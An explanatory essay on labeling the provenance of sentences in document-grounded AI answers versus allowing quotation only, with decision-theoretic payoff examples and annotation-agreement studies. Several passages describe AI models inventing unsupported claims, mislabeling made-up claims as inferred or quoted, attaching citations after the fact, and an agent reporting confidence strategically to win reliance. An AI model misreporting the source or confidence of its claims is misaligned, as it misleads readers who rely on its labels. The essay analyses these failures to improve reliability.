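# Labeling AI Inferences Instead of Forbidding Them

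## Quote-only answers and labeled answers

People use large language models to answer questions about particular documents, such as a contract, a staff handbook or the results of a web search. The answer may contain sentences copied from the documents, paraphrases, conclusions drawn from the documents and facts that appear in none of them, all of which look the same on the screen.

A *quote-only policy* lets a model assert only what a quoted passage states, while a *labeling policy* lets it go beyond its sources if it marks each sentence that does. The quote-only policy makes answers easy to check but excludes some useful conclusions. The labeling policy keeps those conclusions, but its value depends on the model marking sentences accurately and on readers paying attention to the marks.

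### How a model answers from documents

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for software developers, describes two ways that documents reach a model. The model can call a search tool that returns passages, or the developer can choose passages beforehand and place them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. Engineers call the combination of searching and writing *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A typical system cuts its documents into short chunks, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the model the best few along with the question and some instructions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, for example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used chunks of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave their models the top five. If the developer wants citations, each passage carries an identifier, which the model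 writes after the sentence it goes with. An identifier can stand for a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because whole documents are imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model.

The passages add to what the model learned in training rather than replacing it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal model as one that answers correctly when the passages and its own knowledge are together enough, and otherwise declines. Real models often answer anyway. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on three-part questions, with reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the material does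 not cover the average. When the prompt merely introduced the material as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a short instruction to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

That pilot used 30 cases and two small models, well behind the best of late 2026, so its percentages are weak evidence about current leading systems. The effect of the instruction is more informative, because these models could hold back but mostly did not until the prompt required it. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of many models, found a similar pattern when the evidence was incomplete. Most models declined appropriately, but they often invented an answer when an ambiguous question seemed answerable from general knowledge.

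Additions can also be correct. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the passages were insufficient. The rest of the time, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. A rule against additions therefore removes many true statements along with the false ones. Without any rule, readers can't tell which sentences to check.

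### The two policies in practice

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that supported its answers with exact quotations. For each question, the system fetched pages through Google Search and wrote a claim, followed by the title of a page and a quotation from it. After initial training, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. To prevent miscopying, the researchers constrained the model's output so that the quotation field could contain only strings from the retrieved page. They also trained the model on human preferences between pairs of answers.

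Paid raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of a filtered set of questions that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest scores, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. GopherCite is an old system by 2026 standards, and it was never strictly quote-only, because the model wrote the claim in its own words and a strict policy would allow only the quotation.

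Current advice to developers still includes milder versions of the quote-only rule. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having the model extract word-for-word quotations before it carries out its task. The advice does not restrict what the model can say after quoting.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* includes an example of labeling in its sample instructions, though newer models have since surpassed the one they were written for. The instructions tell the model to base its claims only on the supplied context or tool outputs, and to label as an inference any statement the sources do not directly support. This allows inferences but still excludes outside knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* goes a little further for drafting work such as slides, where it allows "clearly labeled assumptions" if there is little to cite.

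A complete labeling policy needs a *provenance label* on every sentence to show where the sentence comes from. Four labels cover the cases.

| Label | What it means | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The sentence repeats the source's exact words | Search the source for the same string, then read around it |
| Paraphrased | The sentence says the same as the source in other words | Compare the sentence with the passage |
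| Inferred | No source makes the statement, but it follows from or rests on what the sources say | Check the passages, then the step from them to the conclusion |
| Model knowledge | The statement comes from the model's training and not from the documents | Look outside the supplied documents |

Researchers have used similar labeling schemes. *GenProve* (2026) instructs a model to label each factual sentence as quotation, compression or inference. It has no label for model knowledge, because it requires the documents to support every factual sentence. Its definition of quotation also allows small rewrites, which an exact string search would miss. *CiteEval* (2025) has a category for the model's inherent knowledge, and others for sentences based on the user's question, the retrieved passages or earlier sentences of the answer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and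 Guestrin (2024) separate quoted, paraphrased and entailed answers, and distinguish the last two by whether any information is lost.

The model-knowledge label carries less information than the other three. It marks a sentence as unsupported by the supplied documents, but it cannot identify a document that does support it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats tracing an output to training data as a separate problem from tracing it to external documents, with its own methods, such as estimating how much particular training examples influenced the output.

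### A worked example

Suppose a model has two documents. Source A contains the sentence "The bridge was closed from 3 to 9 March." Source B contains the sentence "The ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed." A user wants to know whether the ferry ran on 5 March.

Under the quote-only policy the answer consists of two quotations and no conclusion:

> "The bridge was closed from 3 to 9 March." (Source A)
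>
> "The ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed." (Source B)

Under the labeling policy the model can write:

> "The bridge was closed from 3 to 9 March." (quoted, Source A)
>
> "The ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed." (quoted, Source B)
>
> Yes, the ferry ran on 5 March. (inferred from Sources A and B)
>
> The ferry is a small boat that carries about forty passengers. (model knowledge)

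The inferred sentence takes two steps. The fifth of March falls within the closure, so the bridge was closed that day, and the ferry runs whenever the bridge is closed, so it ran. If both sources are true and concern the same bridge and the same year, the conclusion must be true. Joren and colleagues use a similar case to show when passages are enough to answer a question. If one passage names Bob's mother as Alice and another says that all Alice's children were born in New York, the two together establish where Bob was born. A passage saying only that his mother was born in New York would not be enough.

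Even so, a careful reader has reason to doubt the "yes" about the ferry. Source B looks like a timetable rule, and a timetable would not record an exception caused by a storm or an engine failure on 5 March. The label shows the reader which part of the answer that doubt applies to. The remark about the ferry's size has even weaker support. It may be right, or it may describe another ferry in the training data, and the reader cannot tell which from either document.

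The quote-only answer avoids both risks and leaves the reader to do the reasoning. That is easy with two short sentences, but when the premises are scattered over twenty long documents, the user may lose most of what they wanted from the system. The quote-only answer is also not entirely neutral. Placing these two sentences side by side already suggests "yes", and a different selection of accurate quotes could suggest "no". Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

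### The case for each policy

The best argument for quotation is that a simple program can check it by searching the source for the quoted string. Worledge and colleagues matched quotations to sources in this way, and they point out that the reader then only has to verify that the quotation keeps its meaning outside its context. With a paraphrase, the reader must also judge whether the rewording is faithful.

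Quotation also prevents a kind of error that a plain instruction to stay within the sources does not. Mohammadi found that answers written under that instruction contained few new facts but many statements that overstated the source material. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and a score that most programmes require became the score needed. A verbatim quotation would have kept the "many" and the "most". A stronger model that judged the answers flagged added claims of this general kind in 17% and 19% of the parts that the material covered.

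One argument for labels is that people usually ask questions to get a conclusion. In a survey by Worledge and colleagues, people valued language models for putting information together, though they preferred search engines when the stakes were high. A quote-only rule discards both the sound inference about the ferry and the guess about its size. Labels keep both, and a reader in a hurry can skip to the last two sentences of the answer. Strict rules can also make a model too cautious. In Mohammadi's test, the smaller model withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material covered after it was told to stay within the material.

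A matching string proves only that the source contains the words. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, and found no improvement in truthfulness, because a document can support a statement that is false or comes from a work of fiction. Quoting protects against text the model invents, but not against errors in the source. This limits the case for quote-only answers but doesn't refute it, since labeled answers based on the same sources inherit the same errors.

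The main weakness of labeling is that the model writes the labels. String matching can confirm "quoted", but no test that simple exists for the other three labels. If a model labels a claim it made up as "inferred from Sources A and B", the claim becomes more credible than it would be unlabeled. Whether labeling is the better policy therefore depends on how accurately models label their claims and how readers respond to the labels.

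### Support, dependence and use

Whether a label is correct about the text depends on *support*. A source supports a statement if it gives a reader sufficient reason to accept it. One can judge this from the documents and the answer alone, but it is still not easy. In an early round, Mohammadi's hand labels agreed with a judging model's on 28 of 30 parts. The scheme then gained a category for answers with an unsupported claim attached, and agreement in the next round fell to 18 of 30, partly because Mohammadi made mistakes.

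To describe correctly how the model produced an answer, a label must match what the answer depends on. An answer depends on a source if the model would have answered differently without it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Their example is a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have read the answer in the document, or it may have learned it in training and attached the document afterwards. The output is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell which happened by inspecting the text.

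Khan and Bhuyan showed that a few shared words can redirect a citation. One of their models correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved this way for 9–15% of the cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The test does not establish that the model ignored the Ledger article the first time.

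A label can thus be right about support but wrong about dependence. Suppose the model had seen the ferry's March schedule in training and would have answered "yes" without any documents. "Inferred from Sources A and B" would then correctly describe what the sources support, but not how the model reached its answer. *CiteEval* decides such cases by support, since it counts a sentence as the model's own knowledge only if nobody could find it in the context or reasonably infer it from there. A *removal test* checks dependence by running the model again without a source to see whether the answer changes. Dependence hardly matters to a reader who checks both quotations and the step between them. It matters to someone who trusts the label without checking, because a model that answers from memory may keep answering "yes" after the ferry company has changed its rule and Source B has been updated.

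Another question is whether readers use the labels. Asking them whether they trust an answer is a poor measure, because people can say they doubt an answer and still act on it. Acting on an answer is called *reliance*. A labeling policy aims at *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that is higher for statements that are more likely to be true. A traveler who relies on the forty seats as much as on the closure dates has gained nothing from the labels, even if they are accurate. Another traveler might see "inferred", disregard a sound "yes" and stay home, and would have done better without the label.

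## A calculation of when labeling beats leaving the inference out

The traveler who stays home loses nothing compared with suppression, the policy of leaving inferences out, because a quote-only answer would not have contained a "yes". The same is true of any reader who understands the labels, as long as they are accurate. That reader can ignore every sentence not marked as quoted and act on the rest, which is the quote-only answer.

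### Blackwell's theorem and its conditions

Blackwell (1951) studied this kind of comparison in general form in *Comparison of Experiments*. An experiment, in his sense, is any procedure that yields an observation bearing on an unknown fact. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone with the first can match any expected loss attainable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could simulate the second result from the first without knowing the truth. A reader can turn an accurately labeled answer into the quote-only answer by striking out sentences, or into the unlabeled answer by erasing the labels. The labeled answer is therefore at least as useful as either, whatever the reader stands to gain or lose.

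Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates a related argument by I. J. Good with a bet on one of two horses. The bet wins $1 or loses $2, so it is best not to bet if the horses are equally likely to win. A free weather report will raise one horse's chance to three quarters, which makes a bet on that horse worth 25 cents on average. Someone who finds the report useless can still decline to bet, so looking at it cannot lower their expected winnings.

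Neth also lists exceptions. Information can do harm if it is false or takes effort to process, and Good's argument fails when one person decides whether another should have the information. A developer choosing between the two policies makes that decision for readers. The case for suppression must therefore rest on readers who ignore labels, on false labels, or on the effort of reading the extra text. To these, Neth adds that people who doubt they will respond correctly to information can rationally refuse it. On this view, a reader who expects to be swayed by a fluent inference could sensibly ask for quotations only.

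The theorem assumes that people choose the best action given what they have learned, so it doesn't cover readers who ignore labels. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study cases where outsiders apply a fixed rule to data, such as a regulator's significance test. For rules that depend only on the probabilities the data justify, they prove that more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. This means that the average loss over the beliefs that new information might produce never exceeds the loss at the starting belief.

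It also matters whether readers believe an inference too much or too little. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which an action gains 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim's probability is above 60%. When the evidence justifies a probability of 56%, someone who overreacts to it believes 62.5% and acts at an expected loss. Someone who underreacts misses opportunities but never does worse than with no information. So if each inferred statement bears on a separate decision, leaving one out prevents readers from believing it too much, but those who would doubt it too much do no worse seeing it than if it had been left out.

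People can become too confident in a claim by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of its new information and a penalty for misusing it, and shows that advice does harm when the penalty is larger. In the model, people treat the advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on shared evidence. Readers can easily make this mistake with an inference from two quotations, because it contains no evidence beyond the quotations. A label that names both sources at least lets readers see the overlap.

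### Ten statements

Suppose an answer has six quoted statements, each 98% likely to be true, and four inferred ones, each 80% likely. Acting on a true statement gains 1, acting on a false one loses 5, and not acting gains nothing. These numbers are illustrative.

A quoted statement is then worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88 to a reader who acts on it, and an inferred one is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20. Leaving out the inferences leaves six quoted statements, worth 5.28 in total. If the inferences are included and labeled, a reader who ignores the labels acts on all ten statements and gets 4.48, while one who heeds them skips the inferences and also gets 5.28. The table adds a smaller loss and the option of checking a statement, which subtracts 0.3 and reveals whether the statement is true, so the reader acts on it only if it is.

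| What the reader gets and does | Payoff if an error costs 5 | Payoff if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted statements only, acts on all six | 5.28 | 5.64 |
| All ten, ignores the labels and acts on everything | 4.48 | 7.24 |
| All ten, heeds the labels, checks nothing | 5.28 | 7.24 |
| All ten, checks the four inferred statements | 7.28 | 7.64 |
| All ten, checks everything | 6.08 | 6.08 |

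If acting on a true statement gains 1 and acting on a false one loses *L*, then acting without checking on a statement that has probability *p* of being true yields *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only if *L* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 for the inferred statements and 49 for the quoted ones. When *L* is 5, leaving the inferences out is therefore better than showing them to someone who acts on everything. When *L* is 2, leaving them out gives up an expected gain of 1.6.

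Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same threshold in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. They propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At *t* = 0.8 the deduction is 4 points, as in the example.

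Kalai and colleagues add that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which differ by application and by user. This is a good argument for labels, since a developer rarely knows how much an error will harm a particular reader. If half the readers lose 2 from an error and half lose 5, suppression yields 5.46 on average, showing everything without labels yields 5.86, and labels that everyone heeds yield 6.26.

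At a loss of 5, a reader who ignores the labels is not necessarily careless. Acting on a statement is worthwhile when it is more than 83.3% likely to be true, and the ten statements average 90.8%, so a reader who sees no difference among them has good reason to act on them all. Suppression prevents this mistake by discarding, on average, 3.2 true statements and 0.8 false ones.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar trade-off in systems that split an answer into claims, score each one and delete those below a threshold. At settings that required high factual accuracy, the filter often left answers with little or no useful content. The usual measure still counts an empty answer as factual, because it contains nothing false. A quote-only rule removes claims by type rather than by score, but it can also make an answer more accurate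 but less useful.

### Where to spend the checks

With a loss of 5 and no checking, a reader with labels can at best match suppression. Labels have an advantage at that level because the reader knows which statements to check. Checking an inferred statement turns an expected loss of 0.20 into a gain of 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, whereas checking a quoted one lowers its value from 0.88 to 0.68.

If a reader would otherwise act on a statement, checking it prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the check is worthwhile if that exceeds the effort of checking. Checking the quoted statements is therefore worthwhile only when the loss from an error is above 15, and checking the inferred ones when it is above 1.5. Between those two figures, labels show the reader which statements to check. Labels don't affect the choice outside that range, because the reader should check nothing below 1.5 and everything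 above 15.

This rule assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they verified outputs selectively, 38% always and 11% never. If these self-reports are right, about half of users choose which outputs to verify, and labels could improve that choice.

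Without labels, four checks placed at random yield only 5.12, less than suppression. The same four checks placed on the inferred statements yield 7.28. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show that random checking works less well as answers get longer. They built sets of claims from fact-checking datasets, put two false or unsupported claims into each unreliable set, and checked five claims at random. Unreliable sets of ten claims passed 22% of the time, and those of eighty passed 88%. If half of all sets are reliable to begin with, a ten-claim set that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable, but an eighty-claim set that passes has only a 53% chance.

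Bańka and Chudziak left non-random checking to future work, but we can calculate the effect of accurate labels. If an answer has two false statements and both are among four labeled inferences, checking those four finds both. Four random checks would miss both a third of the time in an answer of ten statements, and 90% of the time in an answer of eighty. The benefit disappears if the errors are in the quotations, because a reader who checks only the labeled inferences will miss them.

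Real checks also miss some errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for chains of AI agents: a stronger check is worth using only if the additional errors it catches would have caused a loss at least as large as the extra effort it takes. In the ten-statement example, with a loss of 5, a check that takes 0.3 in effort and catches half of the false inferences gains the reader nothing over skipping the inferences. One that catches 80% brings the total to 6.48.

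If some readers check the inferred statements and the rest act on everything, then at a loss of 5, labeling beats suppression when more than 29% of readers check. At a loss of 10, more than 71% must check. Reading the extra sentences also takes effort. For a reader who checks, suppression becomes the better policy only if that effort exceeds 0.5 per sentence, but for a reader who would skip the inferences, any effort makes suppression better at a loss of 5.

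### One inference labeled as a quotation

Now suppose the model mislabels one of the four inferences as quoted. At a loss of 5, a reader who trusts the labels and checks nothing acts on the seven statements labeled as quoted and gets 5.08, slightly less than the 5.28 from suppression. A reader who also checks the three statements still labeled as inferences gets 6.58, which is 0.70 less than with correct labels but still well above suppression.

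Fallible labels can still help. In the example, they yield 5.08, compared with 4.48 from acting on everything. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence. With fallible labels, however, the reader could do worse than under suppression, because they can no longer tell which six statements are really quotations.

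This loss assumes that the quote-only system would have caught the error. If that system used the same faulty labels to decide what to delete, it would keep the inference too, and both policies would yield 5.08. A string search would expose the false quotation under either policy, but not an inference labeled as a paraphrase.

The example also favors labeling by assuming that the mislabeled inference is as reliable as the others. A model may be more likely to mislabel a claim it has made up. If the mislabeled statement has only a 50% chance of being true, the reader who checks the other three inferences gets 4.78, less than under suppression. Labeling and suppression give equal results when that chance is about 58%.

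The model can also make the opposite error and label a genuine quotation as inferred. A reader who skips inferences then loses 0.88, while one who checks them loses only 0.20, the difference between a checked and an unchecked quotation. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when an unknown fact has only two possible values, two kinds of error are enough to compare sources of information about it. A single accuracy score for labels doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

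### What the model needs and leaves out

To apply the calculation to a real system, researchers would need to measure how often statements with each label are true and how often models confuse one label with another. They would also need the share of readers who act differently because of a label, the cost and reliability of a check, and the harm from acting on an error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to assess readers by comparing their results with a rational benchmark, the expected payoff of someone who uses the same information optimally. In the example without checks, that benchmark is 5.28 when the loss from acting on an error is 5, and readers who ignore labels fall 0.8 short of it.

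The model assigns a value of zero to leaving an inference out, but a person who reads the two quotations may draw the conclusion on their own. If they are right 80% of the time and act without checking, leaving it out has not protected them from error. The model also assigns every statement the same value, though the inference may be the only part of the answer the user wanted.

Labels can affect how readers judge unlabeled statements. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some items made the unmarked items more credible, even after participants learned how the labeling worked. If labeling some statements "inferred" similarly makes unlabeled quotations more credible, readers may stop checking quotations whose sources were wrong.

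The readers in the model also don't learn. In practice, readers who repeatedly find false statements labeled "quoted" may stop trusting that label, and others may stop checking inferences if the ones they left unchecked happen to turn out well.

Incentives may also affect how AIs label inferences. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that chooses what confidence to report based on its own payoff, which depends on whether the user relies on it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms have an incentive to maximize signs of trustworthiness over trustworthiness itself. In the ten-statement example, mislabeling one inference as a quotation raises the number of statements a trusting reader acts on from six to seven, which would benefit a company that profits from reliance, but it lowers the reader's payoff from 5.28 to 5.08.

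## Where paraphrase ends and inference begins

To decide whether a model has mislabeled a sentence, someone must know the correct label. A string search can check a quotation, but telling a paraphrase from an inference requires judgment, and people who sort sentences by hand often disagree about how a sentence relates to its source.

### Definitions based on entailment

The most exact definitions use *entailment*, which holds between two texts when the second must be true if the first is. Worledge and colleagues write *Q* for the passages a sentence cites and *u* for the sentence. A double arrow means each entails the other, and a single arrow means only one entails the other.

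| Type of sentence | Relation to the cited passages | What the writer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains the passages word for word | Add a few connecting words |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Reword, without dropping information, skipping a reasoning step or adding a claim |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Reword, drop information and skip reasoning steps, without adding a claim |
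| Abstractive | *Q* entails only the cited claims in *u* | All of this, and add claims without a citation |

"From 3 to 9 March the bridge was shut" paraphrases Source A in the ferry example, because neither sentence can be true without the other. "The bridge was closed in March" follows from Source A but is less specific, so Source A doesn't follow from it. Similarly, "The ferry ran on 5 March" follows from the two sources together, but they don't follow from it.

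A summary that drops detail and a conclusion that joins two premises therefore fall into the same category. Worledge and colleagues intended this, since their entailed type covers both removing information and contracting logical steps. But it is a problem for a provenance label, because the reader has to check the two differently. The reader can check "closed in March" with a glance at Source A, but checking the ferry's run requires finding both sources and working through the reasoning.

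Two-way entailment is also an imperfect sign of paraphrase. "The bridge was closed for the seven days starting on 3 March" is equivalent to Source A, but a reader has to count the days to see that. The sentence therefore meets the formula for a paraphrase but not the written definition, which rules out skipped steps.

Dropping words can make a claim stronger. If a model cuts the condition from Source B, leaving "The ferry runs", the result is a stronger claim than the one in the source. Even when every word in a summary comes from the original, someone still needs to check that the original entails it.

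### Counting premises, steps and assumptions

Entailment alone can't separate summaries from conclusions, so one could count the assumptions each sentence needs. Each sentence in the table below follows from the two sources if the reader accepts the assumptions in the last column.

| Sentence | Entails its source in return? | Source sentences needed | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 9 March the bridge was shut. | Yes | 1 | None |
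| The bridge was closed from 3 to 9 March, and the ferry runs whenever it is closed. | Yes | 2 | Both sources mean the same bridge |
| The bridge was closed in March. | No | 1 | None |
| The bridge was closed on 5 March. | No | 1 | None |
| The ferry ran on 5 March. | No | 2 | Both sources mean the same bridge and the same year |
| The bridge reopened on 10 March. | No | 1 | Source A gives the whole length of the closure |

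Counting source sentences is easy, but it doesn't reliably separate paraphrase from inference. Wikipedia's rule against combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states starts from a similar idea. The second sentence in the table needs both sources and concludes nothing, and the last one goes well beyond the single source it needs. The count also depends on punctuation. If one document had put both facts into a single sentence, the conclusion about the ferry would need only one premise.

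Another problem with counting reasoning steps is that the total depends on how finely someone divides the reasoning. The answer about the ferry takes two steps, but the first, that the bridge was closed on 5 March, could pass on its own for a restatement of Source A. Even "closed in March" takes a small step, from particular dates to the month that contains them.

Outside assumptions look like a more promising way to tell inference from paraphrase. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document entails it only when combined with outside knowledge. The ferry's run and the bridge's reopening both meet this definition if the sources don't state the assumptions. The test helps find what a reader ought to doubt, and it shows that the reopening rests on a weaker assumption than the ferry's run. However, it would classify some inferences as paraphrases. If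 one document named the bridge, gave the year and contained both facts, the conclusion about the ferry would follow from the text alone. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* also lists vague limits on permissible outside knowledge among the reasons annotators disagree.

None of these counts shows whether a conclusion is valid. Suppose Source B had said that the ferry runs *only when* the bridge is closed. The rule would then be "if the ferry runs, the bridge is closed" instead of "if the bridge is closed, the ferry runs", so a closure on 5 March would permit the ferry to run without establishing that it did. A "yes" would still rest on two source sentences, two steps and the same assumptions. The label "inferred from Sources A and B" would correctly mark the answer as an inference, but the sources would not support that answer.

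People can miss such errors too. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) traces some disagreements about entailment to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. A reader who never pictures a closed bridge and an idle ferry will accept the "yes". In the cases the paper studied, typically only one of the competing labels was correct, so the disagreement came from mistakes rather than different reasonable readings.

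### How well annotators agree on the labels

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, had people apply provenance labels to real summaries and answers, drawn from existing collections of news, government reports, meetings and conversations. Annotators traced each sentence to particular sentences in the source documents and gave each link one of four labels:

- *Quotation*: a full or partial copy of the source sentence.
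- *Compression*: a paraphrase or summary.
- *Inference*: a statement that follows logically from one or more source sentences.
- *Other*: anything else, such as a contradiction or negation.

Each label applies to a link between a summary sentence and a source sentence, so one summary sentence can have several labels. In an example about womb transplants, a summary sentence states that a medical team in Gothenburg transferred embryos to four of nine women. Its link to a source sentence about the four transfers is a compression, while its link to one introducing a professor at Gothenburg University, who spoke about his team, is an inference. A system that gives each summary sentence a single label would need a rule for cases like this.

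The annotation had three stages. Search programs picked out candidate source sentences, GPT-4o proposed links and labels, and eight graduate students reviewed the proposals and looked for sources that GPT-4o had missed. They spent about 510 hours on 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences, or roughly six minutes per sentence. To measure consistency, Zhu and colleagues gave 10% of the examples to different annotators and calculated *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

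κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of paired judgments that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match if annotators picked labels at random in their overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose annotators label half of all links as quotations, 30% as compressions and 20% as inferences. Random labels would match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. If the annotators match on 71% of links, kappa is (0.71 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.53.

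| Source documents | Kappa for which sentences are the source | Kappa for the type of relation |
|---|---|---|
| Single document, Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Single document, English | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Several documents, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Several documents, English | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the annotation is reliable, which is a fair description of the tracing but less so of the labels. In every setting, the annotators agreed more on where a sentence came from than on how it related to its source, and for English, agreement on that relation was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They also started from the same GPT-4o proposals, which probably raised their agreement. The figures combine all four labels, so they don't show how much of the disagreement is about the boundary between compression and inference.

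The definitions may be part of the problem. GPT-4o first sorted links into ten finer relations, which Zhu and colleagues then merged into the four labels. The paper's main text counts paraphrase as compression, but the appendix table showing the mergers puts it under quotation. The same table puts summaries under compression and generalizations under inference. "The bridge was closed in March" is both a summary and a generalization of Source A, because it is shorter and less specific, and the scheme gives no way to choose between the two. Inference also includes "expansion", which can add new details. Under a complete labeling policy, a detail that appears in none of the documents would be model knowledge.

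*GenProve* introduces a second dataset, ReFInE, which borrows these labels but drops "other" as a rare and ambiguous catch-all. Its definitions conflict at the same point. One appendix passage defines quotation as copying or closely paraphrasing the source. Another gives the rules for the three experts who checked the labels. Those rules allow only minor grammatical changes, such as tense or word order, and require the experts to relabel anything looser, so a close paraphrase counts as a quotation only under the first passage.

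The experts' rules are clearer about compression, which must keep the key information. In their example, "The dam releases water because of heavy rain" condenses a longer account of continuous rain, rising water and forced discharge. An inference may combine several sentences or documents, or rest on "reasonable commonsense inference". But the cited sentences must also fully support the statement, without unsupported outside facts, and the rules don't define when common sense becomes an outside fact. *GenProve* doesn't report how often the experts agreed, and it acknowledges that bias may affect labels in subjective cases such as inference.

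### Plausible conclusions

Common sense matters most for conclusions that a source suggests without stating. Researchers study these through *natural language inference* (NLI), a task in which a person or program reads a premise and decides whether it entails a second statement, contradicts it or does neither. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) splits entailed statements into two kinds. An *explicit* entailment follows from word meanings and grammar. An *implied* entailment requires a further step, such as logical reasoning, applying world knowledge or working out what a speaker meant.

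In one of their examples, a shopper curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the cashier he needs to buy one. It is explicit that he needs to buy a bag and implied that the shop doesn't give bags away. This distinction handles the case where one-way entailment failed. "The bridge was closed in March" is explicit because it follows from the meaning of the dates, while the ferry's run is implied because it takes reasoning to infer.

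Trained people can apply the distinction fairly consistently to short texts. The six authors, all experienced with NLI, practiced on 16 examples and compared their answers. They then labeled 200 pairs of statements as explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory, with three people on each pair, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. In a separate check, two of them sorted 80 entailed statements from older datasets into explicit and implied, with a two-rater kappa of 0.77. Both kappas are higher than any in TROVE for type of relation, but the conditions were easier because the raters had written the definitions, the texts were short, and a program had selected equal numbers of each kind for the two-way check.

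The implied category also mixes conclusions of very different strength. When Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers "I am too tired", the dataset treats Sophie's preference not to go as entailed. Havaldar and colleagues define an entailed statement as definitely correct given the premise, yet they ask annotators whether it can reasonably be inferred. Sophie could be tired and still wish she were going. The philosopher Paul Grice called meanings that speakers suggest without stating *implicatures*. Sophie's preference is one, and the bridge's reopening on 10 March is another, because a cooperative writer would have mentioned a longer closure. Havaldar and colleagues accept that readers may differ on whether such a conclusion follows, depending on their personal and cultural background.

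Their results also matter for checking labels automatically. In four older NLI datasets, only 4–16% of the entailed statements were implied rather than explicit. Models trained on any one of three of those datasets recognized 50–53% of the implied entailments in the new dataset and more than 90% of the explicit ones. A checking program built on such data would reject many reasonable inferences as unsupported. The models were small by current standards, so the results point to a problem with the training examples but don't measure what the best systems can do.

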